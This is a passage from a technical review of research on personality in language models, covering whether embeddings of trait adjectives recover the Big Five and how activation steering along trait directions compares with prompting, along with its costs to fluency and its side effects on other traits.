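The extreme adjectives on the "openness" dimension include nine markers of extraversion and only four of openness. The dimension runs from "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" to "creative", "energetic" and "daring", and a reader who saw only these words would probably not call it openness. Yet it predicts fairly well whether GPT-4 was told to write as an open or a closed character. The match with the Big Five is therefore clearer in the design of the stories than in the adjectives meant to reveal it.

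The experiment does show that Llama's choice of adjectives carries information about a character's traits, even though the story never names them. To test whether the Big Five emerge unaided, researchers would need adjectives not selected as markers and stories by people whose personalities varied naturally. Cutler and Condon came closer to meeting the first condition, and they found three factors.

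### No trait system from clustering

In *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025) started from 2,818 trait adjectives collected from earlier psychological research. They used a sentence-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a single vector, on each adjective. They then sorted the vectors with K-means, which divides items into a fixed number of groups so that each item lies close to its group's average. They settled on six groups by trial and error.

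The groups didn't resemble any known set of traits. The tightest group contained words for inadequacy, such as "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unlikable". Bouguettaya and Stuart conclude that the words were organised mainly by negativity and that the result only weakly supports the lexical hypothesis.

This is a weak test of the Big Five, because K-means can't represent a trait with two poles. Factor analysis places "talkative" and "quiet" at opposite ends of one dimension. K-means can only put them in the same group, as if they were similar, or in different groups, as if they were unrelated. The number of groups was also a free choice.

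When Bouguettaya and Stuart clustered 300 questionnaire items into five groups, four corresponded to Big Five traits but none corresponded to extraversion. The clustering method is a more likely explanation than a lack of extraversion in language, because extraversion was one of the three factors that Cutler and Condon recovered and the clearest dimension in the study by Suh and colleagues.

Bouguettaya and Stuart also compared how well the groups and the Big Five describe a million Reddit comments. Fifty Big Five adjectives showed sensible differences between communities. For example, an ADHD forum had the highest share of conscientiousness words, and a marriage forum the highest share of neuroticism words. Of the six groups, a single negative one accounted for over 83 per cent of adjective mentions in most communities. This is evidence that the Big Five are a useful vocabulary for describing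 text, which could be true even if no algorithm would discover them.

### Two axes from 385 trait directions

The three studies above used word probabilities, or vectors from models built to represent text. Geng and colleagues instead analysed trait directions inside a chat model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Their 385 traits came from the online character quiz, in scales such as "joyful–miserable" and "cowardly–brave", so nobody had chosen them to fit the Big Five.

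One study compared two tables of correlations between traits. In the human table, two traits correlate if the same characters, out of 2,000, tend to score high on both. In the model table, two traits correlate if their directions in layer 20 are similar. Across all 73,920 pairs of traits, the entries of the two tables correlated at 0.77. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the traits produced a correlation close to that.

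Synonyms could explain part of this agreement, since any model will give "kind" and "caring" similar directions. Geng and colleagues therefore linked traits that correlated above 0.8 or below −0.8 in the human ratings, and dropped every pair within a linked group. The correlation between the tables fell only to 0.71. The worst matches were traits such as "Coke–Pepsi" and "activist–nonpartisan", which are uninformative about most characters.

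The extraction method may have raised the agreement. The model played five characters for each pole of a trait, or 3,850 roles in total, but there were only 877 different characters, so each was used more than four times on average. If the same character represents both "kind" and "generous", the two directions will overlap partly because of that character, and the characters were chosen using human ratings. In a control experiment on 220 traits for which both methods worked, the correlation was 0.78 with characters and 0.64 with the trait words alone, which suggests that the use of characters explains some of the agreement but not all of it.

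Geng and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the 385 directions. The first component explained 37 per cent of the variance and separated traits such as "knowledgeable", "diligent" and "deep" from "ignorant", "lazy" and "shallow". The second explained 22 per cent and separated warm, friendly and forgiving traits from cold, unfriendly and vengeful ones. The third explained less than 10 per cent.

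Geng and colleagues compare these two components with a result from 1968. Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues had people judge which trait words belong together, then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances reflect the judgements. The words were arranged along two axes, one from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Social psychologists now usually call these axes warmth and competence. The resemblance is plausible, but Geng and colleagues judged it by inspecting the words with the largest loadings and did not calculate a congruence with Rosenberg's axes.

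### How two axes and five factors can both be right

Principal components and psychologists' factors are defined by different criteria. The first principal component captures as much variance as possible, even if that means combining several traits. To get their factors, psychologists usually rotate the components so that each axis lies close to one group of words.

Suppose agreeableness and conscientiousness are the only two traits, and their scores correlate at 0.5. The first principal component is their sum, which explains 75 per cent of the variance. Both traits load 0.87 on it, and a psychologist might label it "good versus bad". The second is their difference, which explains the other 25 per cent and contrasts kind but careless people with careful but cold ones. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives one axis on which agreeableness loads 0.97 and conscientiousness 0.26, and another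 on which these loadings are swapped. The rotated axes explain the same total variance, so the same data can be described with either a dominant evaluative dimension or two recognisable traits.

Rotation has this effect on real ratings too. In Cutler and Condon's reanalysis of the human data, the first of five components accounted for 32 per cent of the variance the five explained together. After a varimax rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles, its share fell to 27 per cent, while the shares of the third, fourth and fifth rose. They suggest that the usual rotation makes the last factors look more prominent than they are.

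But rotating two components only gives two other axes. A five-factor solution requires keeping five components, and Geng and colleagues interpreted only the first two. Those two left 41 per cent of the variance unexplained, and it took 21 components to explain 90 per cent. Rotating five components might produce something like the Big Five, but their experiment only identified the largest dimensions and didn't test this.

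Geng and colleagues also give a participation ratio of 5.16, which could look like support for five factors. This number estimates how many dimensions the data effectively occupy:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one component. Five equal components would give exactly 5, but other patterns can give the same value. Here the first two components contribute about 94 per cent of the sum in the denominator, so the value reflects two large components and a long tail of small ones.

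The choice of words also affects which dimensions are largest. Goldberg's list gives each Big Five trait the same number of adjectives, which keeps any one trait from dominating. A list with many words for cleverness and few for anxiety would produce a large intellectual component and a small neuroticism component, even if both traits were equally important in people.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, an unpublished draft from September 2026, applies rotation to changes in a model's weights. The project trained 134 adapters, small sets of weight changes that each give Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B one trait. *Persona Cartography* (2026) had used the same approach for the Big Five. Factor analysis of the adapters gave five rotated factors, which the draft calls warmth, competence, fearful withdrawal, arousal and imagination. Their best congruences with the Big Five were between 0.41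 and 0.68, below the 0.85 needed for a fair match. The unmodified model's activations showed a similar arrangement when it was given a description of each trait.

The draft is subject to the same objection as the study by Suh and colleagues, because 100 of its 134 traits are Goldberg's markers. According to the project's companion page, *Personality in weight space*, a standard comparison with random data supported nine factors, but the project kept five so that it could compare them with the Big Five. The congruences also need a baseline, because a factor that reflected only general desirability, loading equally on every desirable adjective and equally but negatively on every undesirable one, would have a congruence of 20/√(20 × 100), or about 0.45, with each of the five traits. A congruence of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence of a specific trait, while 0.68 is higher than general desirability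 would produce.

### Personality or word meaning?

A model that has learned only the meanings of trait words could still match human personality ratings, because the ratings may themselves follow those meanings. A match therefore doesn't show that the model has learned how traits go together in people. In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that people who rate someone's personality rely largely on their ideas of which words belong together. A rater who has decided that a colleague is friendly may also tick "generous" without having seen any generosity.

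Cutler and Condon reject this explanation of the ratings, and think that the variation between raters mostly comes from real differences between people. But they conclude that the structure shared across raters is mostly semantic. They don't see this as an objection, because they read the lexical hypothesis as a claim about word meaning. Geng and colleagues similarly take their result as evidence that the structure is latent in language. Their human data are impressions of fictional characters, whose traits come from writers.

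Emotional tone is one part of word meaning that could produce trait-like dimensions. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) measured it using GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. Plisiecki used ratings of 13,915 words to find directions for valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (excited or calm) and dominance (in control or powerless). Plisiecki then found a direction for each Big Five trait from the wording of questionnaire items and how strongly each item correlated with the trait among 307,313 people. A trait's coordinates are the cosine similarities between its direction and the three emotional directions.

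Conscientiousness was the most pleasant trait (0.42 on valence) and was also associated with calm (−0.24 on arousal) and control (0.45 on dominance). Extraversion had the highest arousal, at 0.34. Neuroticism was unpleasant, high in arousal and low in dominance. A model could therefore distinguish these three traits using only the emotional tone of words.

The method's fit for agreeableness was not statistically significant, and the low end of extraversion consisted mainly of adverbs such as "efficiently" and "smoothly", which have little to do with introversion. Plisiecki also placed the 30 facets in this space, and they generally fell near their parent traits. But each facet's position depends on only ten questionnaire items, and most of the facet fits were not significant, so Plisiecki treats the positions as exploratory.

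The most direct check is to run the same analysis on plain text. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, notes from an earlier stage of the adapter project, describes this check. The project had trained each of the 100 adapters on pairs of replies, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. It embedded those replies with a small text-embedding model, subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, and factor-analysed the differences in the same way as the adapters. The average congruence with the Big Five was 0.73 for the text and 0.75 for the adapters. The adapters' structure could therefore have come entirely from the training text, which another language model had written. Geng and colleagues removed near-synonyms but didn't make this comparison, so weaker similarities in meaning could still account for much of the agreement they found.

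The most informative pairs of traits are those that correlate in people but differ in meaning, or the reverse. In people, openness tends to correlate with extraversion, though "imaginative" and "sociable" have different meanings. In the 100-adapter run, Goldberg's intellect factor, his version of openness, had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 with extraversion but 0.58 with conscientiousness. The largest component that Geng and colleagues found also combined "knowledgeable" with "diligent". This pattern looks more like a general idea of competence than the human correlations, although Goldberg's intellect markers are narrower than openness as most questionnaires measure it.

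Researchers could extend this into a systematic test by using text embeddings to predict how strongly each pair of traits correlates in people, then checking whether the model's activations predict the variation that the embeddings do not explain. If they did, the model would have learned something about people beyond which words have similar meanings. The human correlations would have to come from observed behaviour, because personality ratings could themselves reflect similarities in word meaning.

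A second test would avoid trait words. Researchers could give a model many personas, drawn from biographies rather than trait profiles, and count behaviours such as interrupting, checking its work or changing the subject. If factor analysis of those behaviours produced the Big Five, similarity between trait adjectives could not explain the result.

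## How far does steering along a trait direction change what a model writes?

Experiments on steering have produced conflicting results. Frising and Balcells could change which statements Llama chose to describe itself, but saw little difference in its free writing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering worked, though usually less well than describing the personality in the prompt. Blas and colleagues found that steering worked better than prompting in 11 of 14 models. The three groups added the steering vector at different tokens and layers, chose its strength in different ways and judged the results differently.

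### Multiple choice and free writing

Frising and Balcells gave Llama 3.3 70B five extraverted statements, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted ones, such as "I have little to say". They asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As they raised the steering strength α from −0.4 to 0.4, the model switched from introverted to extraverted statements. The switch came in uneven jumps, because a gradual increase in α affects the result only when it changes which statements the model picks.

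The direction computed from activations averaged over the whole prompt steered the model most reliably. The one from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably, even though it had cleanly separated trait adjectives.

Steering stopped working when the prompt also described an extraverted character. Llama chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, including negative strengths that should have made it more introverted.

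To test free writing, Frising and Balcells asked the model to deal with an unhappy customer, describe a difficult decision and name the primary colours. They read the answers without scoring them and saw minimal change. They suggest that personality may show only subtly in such answers, or that a situation such as customer support overrides the vector, as the character description did. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly reports that steering worked well for style cues and simple traits but not for whole identities.

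### Steering compared with prompting

Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured personality with a questionnaire, open-ended answers to a situational judgement test called TRAIT, and a classifier trained on human essays. They set each steering method to the widest range that did not reduce text quality. For extraversion, adding a vector in a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompts on TRAIT and the essay classifier. Those prompts were few-shot, meaning they contained examples as well as instructions. For the other traits, prompting generally did better. An agreeableness vector made the model's tone warmer but did not consistently lead it to offer help or cooperation.

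The trade-off is clearer in their emotion experiments, which used the same methods. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with fluency and coherence scored from 1 to 5.

| Method | Answers showing the intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, high intensity | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in layers 16 and 17, strength 5 | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector in all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
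| Vector in all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Steering outperformed the prompt only at a strength that made the text barely coherent. At that strength, the model's answer matched the intended emotion in only 34 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Frising and Balcells found the opposite, a clear effect on multiple choice and little on free text, so neither format is always easier to steer.

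### Measuring strength in centroid units

Blas and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the best settings because they measured strength in arbitrary units. Suppose the average high-trait and low-trait activations lie 1 unit apart in one model and 800 units apart in another. A vector of length 1 applied at strength 10 would cover ten times that distance in the first model but an eightieth of it in the second. A researcher who stopped at 10 might conclude that the second model can't be steered.

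Blas and colleagues scale each steering vector by the distance between the two poles of a trait. For each pole, they had Llama 3.1 8B generate 35,000 statements and kept 500 that were fluent and not too similar to each other. The vector is half the difference between the average activations, or centroids, of the two sets, so a strength of 1 covers the distance from the midpoint to either centroid, which they call a centroid unit. They calculate this unit separately for each layer, so a strength of 5 means the same relative distance in any layer or model.

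They then searched each layer in steps of one unit, with no upper limit. At each step, the model answered a 120-item questionnaire and a set of open-ended questions, such as what it would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. Its answers to the open-ended questions began with "I would" and ran to at most 64 more tokens. A classifier trained to recognise acceptable English scored their fluency. The search in a layer stopped when any of the following happened:

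- average fluency fell below 95 per cent of its unsteered level
- more than 5 per cent of answers fell below 90 per cent of that level
- the model repeated all its answers word for word for three steps

A small classifier scored the trait during the search because using a commercial model to judge every step would have been expensive. The classifier was trained on the same 1,000 statements used to build the vector and was not given the question, so it gave higher scores to answers that sounded like those statements. For the final comparison, Blas and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and gave it both the question and the answer.

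In one search, Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B scored about 3.7 out of 5 on conscientiousness before steering. A push of nine units along the trait direction at layer 14 raised the score to 5.0, and an equal push the other way at layer 13 lowered it to 1.4. The best strength was therefore nine times the distance from the midpoint to the average conscientious statement, which is one unit.

### Steering beat a standard personality prompt in 11 of 14 models

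Blas and colleagues compared their vectors with P², a standard method that puts a written description of the desired personality in the prompt. The 14 models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters and came from Meta, Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. Each method received one overall score, averaged over the five traits:

steerability = score when steered up + 6 − score when steered down

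A method with no effect scores 6, because the two trait scores cancel out, and a perfect method scores 10. Steering beat P² by 3.6 to 16.4 per cent in 11 models.

These percentages understate the difference because they are based on the whole score, which includes the 6 points a method would score if it had no effect. In Olmo 3.1 32B, steering scored 8.5, which is 16.4 per cent higher than the P² prompt's 7.3. But the average gap between high and low answers was 2.5 points with steering and 1.3 with P², so steering had nearly twice the effect.

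All three exceptions were Gemma models. P² scored higher in Gemma 3 4B (8.7 to 7.9) and in the 27B version (9.0 to 7.5). In the 1B version, steering produced only one usable setting, and the researchers don't know why.

Combining the vector with P² beat either method alone in 13 of the 14 models. In Qwen3 1.7B, P² scored 8.1, the vector 9.2 and the combination 9.6. This result is compatible with Frising and Balcells' finding that a character description cancelled the effect of steering. Their character already chose extraverted statements, so they could see an effect only if the vector overcame the prompt, whereas Blas and colleagues always used a prompt and vector for the same trait and direction.

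The effect also grew fairly steadily with strength. Blas and colleagues tested ten evenly spaced strengths from zero to the best one, for each trait and direction in 13 models, and fitted a straight line to each of the 130 trends. In 89 per cent of the trends, the line explained at least 85 per cent of the variance, which the researchers call mostly linear. This standard is loose, because a straight line would still explain about 93 per cent of the variance over ten such points if the score rose with the square of the strength. Only 48 per cent of the trends passed the stricter threshold of 95 per cent. Researchers can therefore set intermediate levels of a trait, but equal steps in strength may not have equal effects.

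### Does calibration explain the disagreement?

Blas and colleagues attribute the reversal to their calibrated units and unlimited search. This is plausible because the best strengths in the earlier emotion experiments differed so widely between models that a search could easily miss them. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried strengths in the thousands, so weak steering alone doesn't explain their result.

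Nobody has tested the effect of calibration alone. Blas and colleagues also used different statements to make the vector, added it only to the reply, wrote new test questions and used a newer judge. They compared steering only with P², although few-shot prompts had separated high from low extraversion most strongly in the earlier work. Steering also had an advantage because they chose the best of many layers and strengths for it, apparently using the same questions as in the final comparison, while P² has no such settings to adjust.

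Calibration is an even less likely explanation for Frising and Balcells's weak effects, because they had already raised the strength until the text was almost gibberish. They added the vector in all layers, but only at the last token of the prompt, and this probably mattered more. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that changing all layers damages text even at small strengths. Blas and colleagues got the strongest effect by changing every token of the reply, and a weaker one by changing every second token. Frising and Balcells's text may therefore have started to break down before the vector could have much influence on the answer.

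The results of Blas and colleagues are also limited to short answers from instruction-tuned models. The largest models ran in compressed 4-bit form, and the final scores come from a single judge model. Feng and colleagues reported that steering beats P² and nearly matches fine-tuning (average scores of 4.80 and 4.805), but Blas and colleagues say that work could not yet be replicated.

### Choosing the layer and the type of intervention

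Blas and colleagues generally found the strongest effects in the middle layers. Bhandari and colleagues use a hybrid method that steers in two layers. They use a small test push to choose a fixed layer for each trait. For each new prompt, they add the layer where the vector changes the model's next-token scores most. They give the fixed layer a weight of 0.8 and the prompt-specific layer a weight of 0.2.

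In Llama 3 8B, steering with a hybrid of a fixed layer and a prompt-specific layer produced an average gap of 2.64 points between answers steered up and down, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was 1.47 with the fixed layer alone and 0.98 with the prompt-specific layer alone. In Gemma 3 4B, the gaps were 2.8, 2.06 and 1.8, respectively.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the prompt-specific layer adds useful flexibility. However, the hybrid also steers in two layers, while the alternatives steer in one. Comparing it with a method that steers in two fixed layers would show whether adapting to the prompt helps or whether a second layer is enough.

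*The Steerable Self* compares three interventions in small Llama models. Adding a mean-difference vector worked in both directions, and raised the judge's average scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Steering with a probe's weights did not work reliably, and neither did directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along the trait direction:

h ← h − (h·v)v

With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection h·v is 2, so ablation changes h to (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Ablation may have failed partly because it always sets the projection to zero, regardless of where the averages for high-trait and low-trait text lie, and can't be adjusted to push the model further toward either pole.

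The evidence is mixed on whether probes steer as well as mean differences. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered emotions in Llama's layers 16 and 17, they got almost identical results with a probe (74.5 per cent) and a mean difference (74.6 per cent). Blas and colleagues compared six kinds of vector and counted how often each produced the strongest effect on the open-ended questions. A mean difference computed from the statements did so 89.5 per cent of the time, and no probe did so more than 2.1 per cent of the time.

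But the probes came from the yes-or-no replies, and a mean difference computed from the same replies won only 1.2 per cent of the time. The winning vector's advantage therefore came mainly from the text used to make it, not from the estimator.

### Which traits resist steering?

Neuroticism is reputed to be the hardest trait to steer. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta found that agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. The paper's abstract is nearly the same as that of *The Steerable Self*, so the two probably describe one project and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

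Two other studies published enough detail to compare traits. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 5, across five models for Bhandari and colleagues and 13 for Blas and colleagues. The scores for Blas and colleagues come from the small classifier used during the search, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

| Trait | Bhandari: unsteered | Bhandari: steered down | Bhandari: steered up | Blas: steered down | Blas: steered up |
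|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Extraversion | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Agreeableness | 3.8 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Neuroticism | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Neuroticism seems hard to steer when judged by its final score, but not when judged by how much the score changes. In the models Bhandari and colleagues tested, steering raised neuroticism by about 1.9 points, more than any other trait, but it started so low that it reached only 3.6. Agreeableness rose by 0.4 because it was already high. Blas and colleagues found that neuroticism had the lowest score of any trait when steered up, but the gap between its high and low scores was 3.1 points, about the same as for every other trait.

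Steering therefore appears to have little effect in some cases partly because the model already scores near the end of the scale. A model that scores 1.6 on neuroticism has little room to become calmer, and a very agreeable model has little room to become more agreeable. Feng and colleagues describe the same ceiling for conscientiousness in their model.

Raising neuroticism is also hard with prompts, and starting points don't explain why. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) reports that every prompting method tested underperformed on neuroticism, and suggests that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. If so, raising neuroticism should be easier in models without this training, but Blas and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models.

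The studies disagree about openness. Feng and colleagues could steer it almost equally well in both directions, with scores of 4.91 and 4.90. But openness is the hardest trait to lower in both studies in the table, and Bhandari and colleagues found a gap of only 1.2 points between its poles in Llama 3 8B. The gap was 2.8 points in Gemma 3 4B, so the studies may disagree partly because of the models they used.

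### What steering costs

Strong steering can make text less fluent. When Bhandari and colleagues lowered conscientiousness in Llama 3 8B, fluency fell from 4.7 to 3.4 out of 5. One prompt asked how the model would approach an essay for a test. The unsteered model replied with a question about the topic. The steered model wrote that it would "just wing it" or maybe copy from the internet, then that it would play video games, and it ended with broken sentences about how much its brain hurt. This answer is less conscientious, but it also sounds distressed, which is closer to neuroticism than to low conscientiousness.

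The fluency prompt printed in the paper's appendix asks the judge to rate the personality trait instead of fluency. This is probably a copying error, because answers with the lowest possible neuroticism score received the highest possible fluency score. But it is still unclear what the judge was told to measure.

Steered text can be fluent and still be a poor answer. Blas and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for an essay about *Finding Nemo* and switched between three steering vectors while it wrote. In the passage steered toward sadism, the essay described Nemo's devoted father as a manipulator who enjoys his son's suffering. The sentences are mostly grammatical, so a classifier for acceptable English would probably flag few of them.

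Steering reduces quality more in longer conversations. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) gave two copies of a model different personality profiles and had them talk for ten turns. Judges then chose which speaker showed more of a given trait (guessing would be right half the time) and rated how natural the conversation was from 0 to 100. The table compares steering vectors with a prompt that states the desired trait scores.

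| Model and judge | Trait accuracy, steering | Trait accuracy, prompt | Naturalness, steering | Naturalness, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, language models | 77.3% | 63.7% | 2.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, people | 78.5% | 73.3% | 20.2 | 74.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, language models | 74.3% | 65.3% | 7.9 | 54.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B, language models | 80.3% | 51.3% | 21.6 | 39.8 |

Steering made the traits easier to recognise in every comparison, but the conversations sounded much less natural. The language-model judges probably exaggerated the advantage in trait accuracy, which was about 14 points in their ratings but 5 in human ratings. People still rated the steered conversations far below the prompted ones.

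Blas and colleagues reported almost no loss of fluency, but their test was much easier. Their model wrote single short answers with one trait steered. In Cho and colleagues' conversations, each speaker had a target for all five traits, and any odd sentence became part of the context for the next turn. Cho and colleagues were testing their own method, which adds learned vectors to the prompt and then trains the model for naturalness, so they may have tuned the steering baseline less carefully. Their method reached 75.3 per cent trait accuracy in Llama with a naturalness of 43.0, which suggests that a model can express a trait strongly without ruining a conversation.

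Steering usually harms general ability less. Bhandari and colleagues tested steered models on the MMLU knowledge test and on 500 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Llama 3 8B scored 69.3 per cent on MMLU without steering and between 67.1 and 69.7 per cent with it. On ARC, steering changed its score by −6 to +2 points, though with 500 questions, changes of two or three points could easily be chance.

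Ministral 8B lost more accuracy. Raising its neuroticism lowered its ARC score from 83 to 74 per cent, and raising its agreeableness lowered it to 75. Losses of that size are probably real, although Bhandari and colleagues describe reasoning as preserved. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* also found that raising neuroticism, using a learned feature, reduced performance on tasks involving planning, self-control and rule-following.

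Some side effects of steering don't appear in tests of fluency or knowledge. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering toward agreeableness made a model more likely to agree with stereotypes, while steering toward conscientiousness made its language less toxic. Blas and colleagues found that steering one Big Five trait often changed the others.

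## Can one trait be moved without moving the others?

Steering a model toward openness might also make it warmer, either because the directions for openness and warmth overlap or because the model has learned that open people tend to be warm. Researchers check for overlap by measuring the cosine similarity between directions, and they check behaviour by steering one trait and scoring the other four. The results often differ, because steering one trait can change another a lot even when their directions are at right angles, or only a little when they overlap.

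### How much do the directions overlap?

Frising and Balcells found that their five regression directions in Llama 3.3 70B were approximately orthogonal, in layer 18 and elsewhere. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a similar result for three model families. It measures independence by effective rank, which is 100 per cent when vectors of equal length are all at right angles. Vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers-Briggs personality types scored 97 to 99 per cent, while those for an ad hoc collection of traits scored 85 per cent. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the design of the trait framework, not on the model.

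Some of PERSONA's vectors overlap heavily, although Feng and colleagues also call them approximately orthogonal. The paper uses a separate vector for each pole of each trait in Qwen 2.5 7B. The cosine similarity is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless". Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable.

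*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports substantial overlap between the mean-difference directions for different traits in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. In one test, after half of every overlap above 0.5 was removed, the largest remaining cosine in Llama was 0.53. If no other adjustment affected that pair, its original cosine was about 0.78.

A small cosine between two trait directions is weaker evidence than a large one, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. This is 0.016 for Llama 3 8B (d = 4,096) and 0.011 for Llama 3.3 70B (d = 8,192), so a cosine of 0.75 is far too large to arise by chance. But random error in the estimated directions pushes their cosine toward zero. If each estimated direction is the true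 one plus independent random error of equal length, a true cosine of 0.8 appears as 0.4.

Trait vectors can also overlap to some extent even when their effective rank is high. A common definition of effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the vectors' singular values, after scaling those values to add up to 1. By this definition, five vectors with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair still have an effective rank that is 97 per cent of the maximum of 5.

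### The estimator can create or remove overlap

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for extraversion and one for openness, so the model's codes for the two traits are at right angles. Both traits have a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.5 in the texts. Texts that are one unit above average in extraversion are then, on average, half a unit above average in openness. The mean difference for extraversion points along (1, 0.5), and the one for openness along (0.5, 1). Their cosine is

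(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (√1.25 × √1.25) = 0.8

Linear regression gives a different answer. The first number predicts extraversion perfectly and the second adds nothing, so the weights for extraversion are (1, 0). The weights for openness are (0, 1), so the cosine between the two sets of weights is zero. If both numbers also contain random noise with a variance of 1, regression uses each number as extra evidence about the other trait, and the cosine rises to 0.53.

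Both directions are useful. Noise-free regression isolates the direction that encodes extraversion, while the mean difference points toward a typical extraverted text, including the openness that usually comes with extraversion. Steering with a mean difference is therefore likely to have side effects that reflect the texts used to compute it.

Bhandari and colleagues used mean differences and Frising and Balcells used regression, but this probably doesn't explain the conflicting results, because Frising and Balcells first averaged the activations of all characters with the same trait score. In the example, characters with an extraversion score of s have an average openness of 0.5s, so all the averages lie along (1, 0.5). Many sets of weights fit these averages perfectly, and the usual choice, the one with the smallest norm, also points along (1, 0.5). Their method would therefore also give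 a cosine of 0.8.

The traits may have been less correlated among Frising and Balcells's fictional characters than in Bhandari and colleagues' dialogues. Or estimation error may have hidden the overlap, because each direction had far more weights than there were averages to fit them to. Frising and Balcells found that directions for the same trait at different token positions were reasonably similar, so the directions were not pure noise. But all the positions came from the same characters and could share the same errors. Fitting the directions separately on two halves of the characters would show how reliable they are.

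### Removing the overlap left most side effects in place

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether removing the overlap also removes the side effects. They used the mean-difference directions and two-layer steering method from their earlier work. They changed only the directions, keeping the layers, strength and questions the same. In the table, the rows of D are the unit-length directions, G = DDᵀ contains the cosines between them, and I is the identity matrix.

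| Condition | Change to the directions |
|---|---|
| C0 | none |
| C1, soft whitening | D′ = ((1 − γ)G + γI)^(−1/2) D, with γ between 0 and 1 |
| C2, Gram–Schmidt | remove from each direction its overlap with the earlier ones |
| C3, selective | remove an overlap only if its size is above 0.5 |
| C4, partial | remove half of an overlap if its size is above 0.5 |
| C5, symmetric orthonormalisation | D′ = G^(−1/2) D |

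For two directions, the Gram–Schmidt method keeps d₁ and changes d₂ to

d₂ ← d₂ − (d₂·d₁)d₁

It then rescales d₂ to length 1. In the example, the mean differences at unit length are (0.89, 0.45) for extraversion and (0.45, 0.89) for openness. It keeps the extraversion direction and changes the openness direction to (−0.45, 0.89), which has a cosine of only 0.6 with the original. Symmetric orthonormalisation instead turns both directions by the same angle, to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a cosine of 0.89 with its original, and in this case they match the model's underlying codes.

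The models answered interview-style questions from a Big Five questionnaire while steered up and steered down. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table shows Llama 3 8B's score when steered up minus its score when steered down, a difference of at most 4.

| Steered trait | Effect on that trait, C0 | Largest side effect, C0 | Effect on that trait, C5 | Largest side effect, C5 |
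|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | agreeableness, 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 | neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | agreeableness, −3.1 |

With the original directions, steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Making the directions exactly orthogonal (C5) barely helped. Under C5, steering changed the intended trait by 3.1 points on average and each other trait by 2.2, averaged over all 20 combinations of a steered trait and another trait. The average side effect was 2.3 points under C4, which left considerable overlap between the directions.

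Steering Ministral 8B also had large side effects, but it hardly changed the model's neuroticism. The effect was 0.7 points with the original directions and close to zero under C4 and C5. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that the model's training suppresses neurotic answers.

The Gram–Schmidt results are more encouraging than Bhandari and colleagues suggest. The average side effect in Llama was 1.6 points, the smallest of the conditions with full published results. Steering meant to raise conscientiousness or extraversion instead lowered that trait by about 3 points. Because the effect is reversed but normal in size, it looks more like a sign error than proof that the method destroys the meaning of the traits, as they say it does. They computed the directions with QR factorisation, which determines each one only up to its sign, so multiplying these two directions by −1 would probably fix them.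 Conscientiousness steering would then change openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by at most about 0.2 points, though it would still lower extraversion by 2.3.

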